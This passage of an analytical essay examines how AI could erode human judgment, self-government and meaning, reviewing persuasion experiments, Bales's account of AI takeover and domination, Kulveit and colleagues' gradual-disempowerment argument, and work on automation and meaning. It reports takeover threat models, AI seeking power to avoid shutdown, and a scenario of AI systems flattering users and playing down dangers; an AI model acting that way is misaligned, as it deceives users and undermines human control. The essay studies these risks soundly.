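Experiments can test how much people trust an AI's claims and whether it matters to them that the claims are true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI.

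| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When it had to write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

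Accuracy seemed to matter little. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned persuaders to tell the truth or not. They suggest that in a quick conversation, people judge a case partly by how many claims someone makes for it.

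Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, AI raised much more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. People who use a chatbot every day have many such conversations.

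Persuasion by facts can also make people's beliefs more accurate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that, in large earlier experiments, AI persuaded people mainly by offering facts and evidence, and much less by tailoring its message to the person. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) applied this kind of persuasion to conspiracy theories. It found that talking to an AI weakened people's belief in them, and it followed participants for two months. This suggests that argument can change the minds of people who hold false beliefs.

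Later findings are more mixed. Costello and colleagues (2026) reported that language models can also effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

Whether AI leaves people better informed therefore depends heavily on how accurate the model is and what the people running it want. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. An accurate model could persuade doctors that the painkiller is dangerous before a medical journal would. But if doctors cannot tell a model's true claims from its false ones, someone else has to check them.

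### What would stop people from correcting their errors

The persuasion experiments mostly concern mistaken beliefs. A model that makes false claims can mislead people, but the effect of a single conversation largely fades, and people who believe conspiracy theories can change their minds. It is more worrying that people had trouble spotting inaccurate claims, though societies have fact-checkers, expert witnesses and scientific referees for this kind of weakness.

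The ChatGPT conversations are at most evidence of reduced diversity, and may reflect only changing habits of use. Reduced diversity can be a good sign. Opinions on the painkiller, for example, would become less varied once doctors learned that it was dangerous. None of these studies tested whether contrary evidence would still reach people and change their minds, so they cannot establish whether people have converged on the truth or merely on one another.

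Only in the formal models does a society actually lose the ability to correct its errors. In the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, people stop producing the evidence. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, people keep producing it, but their own opinions, echoed back to them, outweigh it. Both mechanisms are coherent, but each depends on a quantity that nobody has measured in real life. The first depends on how readily people give up investigating, and the second on how much weight people and AI systems give to each other.

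The models also leave out most of the institutions that correct errors. The people in them learn from their own efforts, from pooled findings or from an AI, but they have no court that can demand documents and no statistics office that counts deaths regardless of what anyone expects. Such institutions could break the loop by supplying evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's opinion, but they could also fail like everyone else if they relied on the same AI. The hospital can still discover that the painkiller is dangerous if it counts its returning patients itself and someone who doubts the drug's safety can see the figures.

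## Self-government: how people could keep their offices and lose their influence

Suppose researchers do find out that the painkiller is dangerous. A regulator still has to withdraw it, a court has to enforce the ban, and voters need some way to punish a government that does nothing. If none of them can change what happens, the discovery saves no one. A society could therefore know what was wrong and still be unable to govern itself.

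A society could lose self-government without abolishing a single office. The British monarch still has to approve every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708. The worry is that AI could leave voters, ministers and judges in much the same position, with a role in every decision but no influence on the outcome.

### What AI would gain and people would lose

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) asks what it means for AI to gain power and for humanity to lose it. He starts with two senses of "power". Power over someone is the ability to make them do things they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the ability to carry out a wide range of actions, which people gain from sources such as money and technology.

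One party's gain in the second kind of power need not cost anyone else anything. A researcher who cures cancer may become very rich, but everyone else becomes healthier. Power over others is different when it is illegitimate, which Bales calls domination, because nobody can dominate without someone else being worse placed. (A basketball coach who sets the players' training with their consent has power over them but does not dominate them.)

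Arguments that AI will seek power are mostly about power to do things, since money and computers help with almost any goal. Bales points out that human disempowerment does not follow directly from this. Whether it happens depends on how AI systems gain their power and what they do with it. He distinguishes three things people could lose:

- Under domination, someone or something else holds illegitimate power over them.
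- Under incapacitation, they can no longer build a good life, for instance because they cannot get food, shelter or company.
- Under disenfranchisement, humanity has no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

These losses need not occur together, as a few imaginary worlds show:

| Imaginary world | Domination? | Incapacitation? | Disenfranchisement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems run everything and keep people comfortable | Yes, if nothing makes the systems respect people's interests | No | Yes |
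| A few people command the AI systems and keep everyone else comfortable | Yes, of everyone else | No | No, because some humans still decide |
| AI systems leave the Earth to people and settle the rest of the galaxy | Not necessarily | No | Yes, largely |
| AI systems take the land and energy that people need | Not necessarily | Yes | Probably |

The second row may seem odd because, on Bales's definition, humanity keeps its influence even if one dictator exercises all of it. But self-government belongs to people collectively, so billions of people could lose it to a few others as completely as to machines.

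Bales then considers two reasons why powerful AI systems might take control of people, which are to use their labour and to avoid being switched off. But a weak system could not control people, and a very strong one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. These reasons therefore apply only to systems in between, a range he calls the "Goldilocks zone". Even there, an AI system might do better by trading with people than by fighting them, as countries often do. AI systems could also harm people without controlling them, by using up resources. That danger is greatest if their goals are vast and long-term, such as making as much money as possible for ever, and much smaller if their only goal is to advise on one share purchase in the next minute.

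Bales ends with ten claims that he thinks deserve further study. Four concern goals: that some AI systems will pursue them, that some of these goals will be vast, that people will not control the goals well enough, and that the goals will give the systems a reason to seek power. Three concern ability: that the systems will outperform people at important tasks, that they will outnumber people, and that people will voluntarily give them a great deal of power. The last three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than cooperation, and that AI systems will gain power in ways that make others lose theirs. People could lose power even if some of these claims are false, but the most radical losses depend on strong versions of them. Bales considers the arguments for these strong versions speculative and the matter unsettled.

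His analysis covers AI systems that actively seize power. He sets aside the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to understand or influence, although he counts this as disempowerment too.

### Why institutions serve people at present

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people in order to function, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more. It is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on people.

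People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the buyers earn money themselves. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. States need taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that depended on educated workers and willing troops had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Cultures depend on people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them.

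In all three cases, AI could do the work instead. A company that has a person check every decision may lose customers to a faster rival that does not. A government may automate its army because it fears that another country will. Krook expects autonomy to decline as people hand over their own choices, but pressure from rivals would affect even people who kept making theirs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can spread harm between governments, markets and public opinion, even though these might be expected to keep one another in check. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to sway both governments and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one area can also make people rely more on another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they become more dependent on it at a time when it has less need of them.

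The early stages could look like success, with less crime, better public services and rapid growth. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may be better off than before while their share of influence shrinks. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art reaches a wider audience than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

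The argument depends on AI eventually doing almost all work better or more cheaply than people. If some essential jobs still need people, those workers will keep some bargaining power, perhaps a great deal.

### From wages to political leverage

People could become richer and politically weaker at the same time. Suppose a country produces 100 units of income a year, and workers receive 60 of them. AI then triples the country's income but does most of the work, so wages fall to a tenth of the total. The state taxes all income at 30% and starts to pay part of the revenue to households.

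| Invented figures | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from owning capital | 40 | 270 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Tax revenue from wages | 18 (60%) | 9 (10%) |
| State payments to households | 0 | 50 |
| Household income from after-tax wages and state payments | 42 | 71 |
| Share of that household income that the state controls | 0% | about 70% |

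Households without capital have gained a lot, and the state still has 40 units left for schools, hospitals and everything else. But before AI, a general strike would have cost the state most of its revenue, including the 18 units from wages, because factories could not run without workers. Now the machines would keep running, and a strike by everyone who still has a job would cost the state 9 of its 90 units. The state can cut household incomes by 70% by stopping its payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same reversal, in which citizens lose their economic influence over the state and the state gains influence over them.

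People may also notice their loss of influence too late. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise in the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete. Workers could therefore have good reason to support automation until shortly before it took away their leverage.

The last step in this chain, from tax to politics, is the hardest to establish. Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that collects little tax from its citizens needs less from them, and it can use its other income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

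Norway is a counterexample, since it grew rich from oil and remained a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that easy revenue does less damage to institutions that already work. Norway also still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, so it is weak evidence about a state that does not need its people for anything.

Retired people cannot strike, but politicians court them for their votes, so people can have political influence without economic leverage. That influence depends on officials, judges and police officers, who make sure that the losers of an election leave office. If AI systems did these jobs on the government's behalf, voters would depend on whoever controlled the systems to respect the result.

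### When deliberation looks like a waste of time

Even an elected government that wants to obey its voters needs people who understand the decisions it faces. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how it might lose them. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible dangers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

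In a hypothetical coastal town, the council sets its budget after weeks of public hearings. It buys an AI system that ranks the town's problems in minutes, largely by how angry residents are about them online. After a flood of complaints about potholes, the council moves money from the sea wall to the roads. The next year the complaints are about something else, but the sea wall again gets less money. The hearings begin to look like a slow and expensive way to reach a conclusion the council already has, so it shortens them. The engineers who understood the sea wall find other jobs. Ten years later the councillors still vote on the budget, but nobody in the town hall can tell whether the system's proposal is any good.

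Sahoo expects something like this to happen in whole countries, in three steps. The first is salience capture, in which whatever attracts attention gets the money. The second is capacity cascade, in which expertise declines until nobody can challenge the system. The third is value lock-in, in which the system keeps pursuing the priorities people gave it years earlier, even though their views have changed. People keep their votes throughout. They may also have a formal right to object, but if AI auditors review the objections and almost never uphold them, this right can make matters worse by making the decisions look accountable.

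Sahoo puts this into an equation for C, the capacity of human institutions to contest and change what AI recommends:

C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − α),

where D is the share of decisions that people leave to AI, δ is the rate at which delegation wears capacity away, and α is a further loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused. The paper sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If AI made every decision and nobody deliberated, capacity would therefore fall by 17% a year, and less than 4% would remain after 18 years. In the simulations, recovery becomes infeasible after about 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards such as a right to contest decisions.

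The model assumes much of the decline it appears to predict, so these figures are not a forecast. Its equation has no term for training new experts, which means capacity can only fall or stay level. Sahoo's historical evidence, a reported fall in US federal spending on prevention from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, is also weak. Sahoo also puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending in 2007, which cannot be right, because the government spent more than $2 trillion that year. Even if the fall did happen, most of it came before governments used AI in this way.

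The mechanism is plausible because it needs only a busy council and a skill that people lose when they stop practising it. Sahoo proposes that governments accept some inefficiency by protecting the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems and requiring people to deliberate on certain major decisions, even if AI could decide them better. This would keep people able to govern, much as drills keep fire crews able to fight fires.

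### Whether AI could represent people better

Existing institutions often represent people badly. Few voters have time to read a bill, and most never meet the official who decides their case. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes posted on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. It also argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to hand over control to aligned AI, which does what the people it serves intend, could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues themselves include AI delegates among their possible remedies.

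AI may also help people deliberate with one another. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments in which a language model mediated between people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. The model drafted a statement for each group and revised it after the members criticised it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups became less divided. People supplied the opinions and judged the results, so the model helped them deliberate without deciding for them. But an agreed statement gives a group influence only if somebody with power has to take notice of it.

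A delegate that decides on someone's behalf has a harder task, because people often want incompatible things. An online commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper pointed out that if a choice has one good and one bad consequence, an AI can change what a person wants by making either one more vivid. People may also prefer not to think about a problem. If a resident of the coastal town told her delegate that she was tired of hearing about the sea wall, an obedient delegate would stop mentioning it.

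People can delegate decisions and still keep control. A client who hires a lawyer can ignore the lawyer's advice or find another lawyer. People with AI delegates would have similar control if they could tell when a delegate was serving them badly, and could overrule or replace it. If they could do neither, they would no longer be governing themselves, even if their delegates represented them well.

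Kulveit and colleagues also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because competition between institutions would continue. Two rival countries might both have perfectly faithful AI advisers, and each adviser might conclude that its country had to automate its army before the other did.

### Owners, voters and the law

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also challenges the economic part of the argument, on the grounds that people will still own the machines even if wages disappear. If AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push these down to the cost of running them, because AI is easy to copy, and governments could tax whatever is left. Humanity as a whole might therefore keep its economic power, although, according to the notes, a small number of people would probably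 hold most of it.

In the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one of its authors told a critic that ownership does not guarantee control, since shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing. The critic replied that companies still mostly serve their shareholders. History offers the author some support. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs could own property. AI systems cannot compete with human owners in the same way unless the law lets them own things, and the author expected the safeguards to fail first over AI rights.

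Careless owners might also lose less influence than expected. Another participant quoted an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems hold 1% of the world's resources and people hold 99%. The AI systems use all of their resources to influence the long-term future, while people use only a tenth of theirs. The AI systems then contribute 1 part in 10.9 of the resources used for this purpose, which gives them about 9% of the influence. People keep about 91%, which is less than their share of the resources but still most of the influence.

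Voters could also tax AI profits, require human oversight of critical decisions, or restrict what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues propose such measures but expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because a rule that costs companies or countries a lot of money gives them a strong reason to evade it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic. It argues that if the process is gradual, people will understand it better as it unfolds and may have AI to help them respond. It also argues that only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each has a reason to keep its promises.

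A ban on AI ownership could do a great deal of good if voters passed it early, but a ban passed thirty years later would help them only if the courts and police still answered to them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how its optimistic view could prove wrong. In one scenario, about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. Many users come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue projects of their own, or that nothing beyond the next twenty years matters. A minority still wants truthful AI, but it starts fewer companies and uses AI less, so its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. The AI systems are not trying to seize power, but they do not fully serve people either. The paper finds this scenario more convincing than expected. If alignment is solved, however, it finds it much harder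 to see how everyone could lose power, and guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

### If a few people keep the power

In online debate, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger have a reputation for holding that gradual disempowerment is a problem but not an existential threat by itself. Two comments on Kulveit and colleagues' paper explain the reasoning behind this position. The first commenter agrees that society probably serves people partly because it relies on their work, but predicts a "scary power concentration" rather than "complete disempowerment". This commenter does not see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why no politician would win votes by opposing giant AI projects while people starved. The second commenter doubts that the process would happen at all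 if developers could align AI systems at little extra cost, and worries more that some people would use AI to seize power from others.

These are strong objections to the claim that every human would lose power. Somebody has to own the companies and command the armies, and people in those positions usually try hard to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues describe general pressures and historical parallels, but they don't explain in detail how the last owners and commanders would lose control.

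The objections give much less reason to think that most people would keep their influence. In the example with invented figures, households lose their leverage whether the 270 units of capital income go to a thousand families or to AI systems. The critics disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about who would end up in charge.

Permanent rule by a few people would be an existential catastrophe unless humanity's potential survived as long as some humans were still in command. That condition is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's shrieks and Ord's unrecoverable dystopias, which can happen under human rulers, although much would depend on what the rulers did with their power. On a capacity-based definition, permanently excluding nearly everyone from government would be an existential catastrophe even if the rulers were generous.

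The disagreement still matters in practice. Laws about who may command AI systems, and independent checks on the companies that build them, could help prevent a few people from seizing power. They would do less about a gradual shift that nobody directs.

### Good treatment from rulers nobody can remove

Suppose the state in the example pays every household generously for a hundred years and never threatens anyone. Its citizens are still not free by Pettit's standard of freedom as non-domination, which Sparrow applies to friendly AI, because the payments continue only as long as the government chooses. They would be free on a common view of freedom, which requires only that nobody actually interferes with them.

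This dependence may also make people less willing to criticise the government. A teacher who knows that it controls 70% of her income may decide to keep quiet, even if no official has ever told her to. She would have less reason to worry if the government needed her taxes and feared losing her vote.

People disagree about what makes power illegitimate. Bales compares two views of when power over someone is domination. On the first, which he favours, it is domination unless the holder uses it in order to benefit that person. On the second, it is not domination if the person benefits, whatever the holder's motive. An AI system that paid people well only because it needed their labour would dominate them on the first view but might not on the second. Both views concern how power is used, whereas Pettit's test also covers power that nobody has used.

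Bales allows that AI systems might build institutions through which they stopped one another from harming people. This would protect people, perhaps better than many human constitutions have. But if only the AI systems could change these institutions, people would still have to rely on the systems to keep the institutions in place.

In a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that gradual, peaceful disempowerment could even be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He noted that the aristocracy lost much of its influence because of the industrial revolution, and that people generally do not regard this as bad. The comparison is a good reason not to treat every decline in a group's influence as a harm. But the aristocrats' descendants became citizens who could vote governments out like anyone else, and humanity may not have a similar place in a society run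 by AI.

People's share of influence is therefore a poor guide to whether they are free. A voter in India has far less influence on a national election than a voter in Iceland, but is not less free for that reason, because Indian voters can still act together to remove their government. By the same standard, people could give AI systems a very large role in government without being dominated, as long as they could still take that role back.

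## Meaning: whether a people can lose the ability to make sense of its life

People who can take decisions back from AI systems also need some idea of what they want to do with them. KunYuan counts the making of meaning among the capacities whose loss could be existential, but "loss of meaning" covers at least three different things. Take a lighthouse keeper:

- **Despair.** He feels that his life is pointless.
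- **Redundancy.** An automatic lamp has replaced him, so no ship depends on him any more.
- **Loss of concepts.** His village raised its children to keep the light and had no other idea of a good life, but ships no longer pass. He can still climb the tower and light the lamp, but nothing he does there counts as keeping watch.

Of despair, redundancy and the loss of concepts, only the last is clearly the loss of a capacity, because the villagers can no longer tell what would make an action worth doing or a life a success. Despair can lift while everything else stays the same. A redundant keeper no longer contributes but still has his abilities, and he may be delighted to sleep through the night.

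### The Crow after the buffalo

The best-known account of such a loss is *Radical Hope* (2006), by the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear. It concerns the Crow, a nomadic people of the western United States who lived by hunting buffalo. Near the end of the nineteenth century the buffalo disappeared, and the Crow moved onto a reservation under pressure from the government. The Point's *On Preservation* recounts that their chief, Plenty Coups, later told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman, who could not get him to talk about anything after the move. Plenty Coups explained that the hearts of his people had fallen to the ground, and "after this nothing happened".

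In fact a lot happened, some of it through Plenty Coups, who led several delegations to Washington. Lear asked what the remark might mean if it was true and not just an expression of grief.

His answer begins with counting coups, the practice that gave the chief his name, which the philosopher Charles Taylor describes in his 2007 review of the book for The New York Review of Books. A Crow warrior could count coups by planting a stick in the ground in front of the enemy, which bound him to defend it until he won or died. This forced other tribes to recognise a boundary, and because the Crow followed the herds, they had to keep redrawing their boundaries. Children were named after these exploits, women danced to honour them, and warriors prayed to succeed in them.

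On the reservation a man could still push a stick into the ground, but without war between the tribes, this could no longer be an act of counting coups. Lear compares two ways of failing to order a buffalo burger. In one, a customer tries to order and the waiter explains that the last buffalo is gone. In the other, restaurants no longer exist, so nothing anyone says could be an order.

This is why Lear says the Crow lost concepts as well as goods. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." The Crow could still look for food and shelter, or consider whether to send their children to school, but they no longer knew what courage required, what a chief was for, or what a father should teach his son.

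In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009), Hubert Dreyfus objected that both burger cases show only that something has become impossible, since people can still long for restaurants. He argued that a way of life becomes unintelligible when people can't see why anyone ever wanted it, as can happen to someone who has fallen out of love. Lear replied in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that the Crow faced a breakdown of practical intelligibility, which is easy to overlook if one treats the problem as theoretical. A Crow grandmother might explain counting coups well to a child, but neither could plan a life around it.

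Dreyfus's distinction matters for the AI-run world because if its people could not imagine why anyone had ever wanted to argue about laws, they would feel no nostalgia and would not try to recover what they had lost. Still, such a change need not be for the worse. Dreyfus's example is a devotee of buffalo burgers who becomes a crusading vegetarian, which many would call progress.

The Crow found a new way of life partly through a dream. Plenty Coups had gone into the wilderness to seek a vision, as Crow custom encouraged, and reported a dream that foretold the end of their way of life but promised that they could survive if they listened like the chickadee, a small bird that learns by watching others. He persuaded the Crow to take up farming and make a wary alliance with the government, and he urged the young to go to university. Delegations to Washington helped the tribe keep large territories.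 Lear called this attitude radical hope, or hope for a good that people do not yet have the concepts to understand. Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government, and Lear declined to say which of the two was right.

Even the old concept of counting coups eventually returned. In *Radical Hope Retrospective*, a University of Notre Dame interview, Lear described an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago, the first there with a Crow curator, Nina Sanders. At a ceremony celebrating it, a tribal leader told Sanders that she had counted coups, which Lear remarked had taken a hundred years.

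The case is good evidence that people can survive while the ideas that organised their lives stop working. It is weaker evidence about what caused their suffering, because the Crow lost their food supply and much of their independence at the same time. Lear also stressed that he did not know what Plenty Coups meant, only what he might have meant. The Crow recovered, although not securely. When Lear spoke at the tribal college, the elders wanted to know how the Jews had survived, because they weren't sure that the Crow would still exist in fifty years.

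The Crow lost the concepts they had, but they could still make new ones from their own traditions. Their case therefore does not show that a people can lose the capacity to make meaning altogether. For humanity to lose that capacity, it would also have to lose the ability to make new concepts from its traditions.

Taylor gives a reason to expect modern societies to cope better. If classical concerts disappeared, a virtuoso violinist would suffer a hard blow but could still succeed as a spouse, a churchgoer or a campaigner without the violin. Among the Crow, nearly every role was tied to hunting and war. His point is reassuring if AI takes over a few professions, but less so if it changes most kinds of work, study and art within a generation. The Crow also rebuilt their lives through farming, law and politics, where their own efforts made a difference.

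### When machines do everything better

John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) considers what would be left for people to do if machines made their efforts unnecessary. In a passage quoted in Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, he defines obsolescence as no longer being useful, which does not involve death. He welcomes the end of work because he thinks work is bad for most people. He worries more about automation in the rest of life, because it undermines achievement. According to the Dublin Review of Books, his main point is that machines that do everything break the link between people and the objective world. For example, someone who spends ten years looking for a cure has achieved little if a machine would have found it in a few days.

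IEET's *Automation and Utopia Is Now Available* describes two responses that Danaher considers. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology to remain useful, but he doubts that this is practical or as desirable as it sounds. In a "virtual utopia", they stop competing with machines and spend their time inventing and playing games and exploring virtual worlds. He recommends the second, even though it may look like a retreat.

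Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts from a more extreme case, a "post-instrumental" world in which AI has gone well and no practical purpose requires human effort. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom finds the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem, because a culture of leisure could teach people to live well through art, sport, nature and conversation. Bostrom is more troubled by what he calls deep redundancy, in which even self-improvement needs no effort. Tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and an AI could edit a new language into their brains.

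Bostrom is nevertheless optimistic. He argues that lives in this world could be so rich in pleasure and beauty that they made up for a lack of meaning, and that AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". He also questions whether meaning requires a contribution at all. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory says that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Redundant people could not do this, but they could still love and appreciate what is good, perhaps better than people do now, and Bostrom asks why that should not be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither shows how to weigh pleasure against meaning nor defends his own theory of meaning against its rivals.

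Bostrom's reply works fairly well against redundancy. Parents do not love their children less because a hospital could have kept them healthier, and golfers play knowing that nobody needs the ball in the hole. Who thinks of the purposes matters more for the loss of concepts. Danaher's players invent their own games, so they keep deciding what is worth doing. People who only took up challenges designed by an AI might feel just as fulfilled, but could gradually lose the habit of asking what they wanted to do.

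Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, puts this danger at the centre of *The AI Mirror* (2024). She takes from José Ortega y Gasset the idea of "autofabrication", which Graeff's review of the book (2025) quotes as "the task of making ourselves". On this view, human beings have no fixed nature, so they must keep deciding what to become. Vallor told New Humanist (2024) that AI systems can reflect only the past, because past data is all they have. If people let these systems plan the future, they will stay on their present paths and may forget that they could ever have left them. Lee (2025), also reviewing the book, considers this contrast between backward-looking prediction and moral imagination her most original claim, but finds her practical proposals short on detail.

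Her premise is harder to defend after the mathematical results of 2026. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. The papers contained more than 372 full or partial proofs of open problems, of which about 300 had passed formal verification. OpenAI has retracted some of the papers because of mistakes. But a system that settles even a few dozen open questions does more than repeat old answers, even if it mostly combines ideas already in the literature.

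Vallor's moral claim may still hold. Mathematicians had already decided that these problems were worth solving, whereas she is concerned with deciding what is worth wanting. Her worry would also apply if AI systems could go beyond past ideas and imagine better ways to live, because people would then have even less reason to practise doing so themselves.

### What mathematicians lost in 2026

More than a hundred mathematicians wrote about the October release on the blog Proofs and Prompts, and their accounts are the most vivid record so far of what happens to people's sense of purpose when AI changes their work. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, reported that every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public had been resolved overnight. Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on one conjecture, compared the experience to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, only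 for a company to dynamite the site and hand over the bones. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, grieved less for the answer to her problem than for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on it.

These testimonies are not a survey, and people in distress had more reason to write. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians Are Grappling With the Possibility That AI Might Eclipse Them* gives a calmer picture. Its reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July, and many were optimistic about their own work in the near future. Even those who expected AI to overtake them at everything said that this would not change why people do mathematics. The interviews took place before the October release, so some may have changed their minds. Mathematicians are also unusual in how much they love their work, so their reactions are weak evidence of how accountants or call-centre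 staff would react.

Most of what they describe is despair or redundancy. It would be a loss of concepts only if "solving an open problem" became something that nobody could attempt. That could happen if AI answered every question as soon as someone asked it, because a person can't be the first to solve a problem that a machine has already solved. Chess players have avoided this loss because a champion only has to beat other people. Noahpinion's *The End of the Age of Heroes* quotes a post by Kirwin Hampshire, who seemed to foresee something like this loss when he wrote of the sun setting on "our heroic age". For now, mathematicians are closer to the customer who learns that a favourite dish is off the menu, because plenty of problems remain open.

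Some mathematicians are already revising their idea of what their work is for. In September, 25 leading mathematicians, including Duminil-Copin (Revue21, *Maths et IA*), argued in an open letter that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and warned that a flood of results could work against that goal (Mint, *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*). Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of mathematics and theorems its residue. In Nautilus's *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience admits that the profession had come to attach more prestige to proofs than to understanding, and suggests that people could now "digest" what AI proves.

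Valuing mathematics for understanding proofs rather than for finding them first resembles how the Crow kept the word "courage" but broadened its meaning. It may console people only until AI explains proofs better than they do. But a student still has to understand the proof, however good the explanation is, so this purpose should be harder for AI to take away than being first.

### Whether meaning belongs in the definition

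The loss of meaning is hard to fit into a definition of catastrophe. People find meaning in religion, children, gardens and football, so humanity has no single source of it to lose, and they often find it again after terrible losses. Its loss is also hard to detect. Contented people may have stopped asking what their lives are for, while the mathematicians who wept in October may be happily studying proofs by spring. Writers on existential risk offer little guidance. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, reports never having seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means.

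The best argument for including meaning is that people without shared purposes have nothing to use self-government for. Suppose the inhabitants of the AI-run world won back the right to vote on every decision. If they had only ever chosen among pastimes that machines designed for them, they might not know what to vote for, and might hand the decisions back to the machines within a year.

But democracies function without a common purpose. The residents of the coastal town can decide whether to repair the sea wall even if religion matters most to some of them and surfing to others. They still have to care about something beyond their own comfort that day, such as their grandchildren's houses, and they need a language in which to argue about it. So self-government requires people to have purposes of their own and to be able to discuss and change them.

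This supports only a narrow criterion, under which a people's loss of meaning would be an existential catastrophe only if it were a lasting loss of the ability to form new purposes and revise old ones. The Crow kept that ability through the worst of their history. Despair and redundancy would not meet the criterion, however painful, because people could suffer both and still decide together what to do next. The end of one set of concepts would not meet it either. If it did, the decline of chivalry would have been a small step towards an existential catastrophe.

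On this narrow reading, meaning overlaps so much with judgment and self-government that a definition that left it out would miss few cases. The most likely exception is a society whose members reason carefully, know the facts and hold real votes, but take all their aims from a culture that AI systems produce. Even these people would arguably lack some judgment, because framing a problem includes asking what matters, and they would be unlikely to notice if their culture left out the aim most worth pursuing.

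## When a loss of capacity becomes permanent

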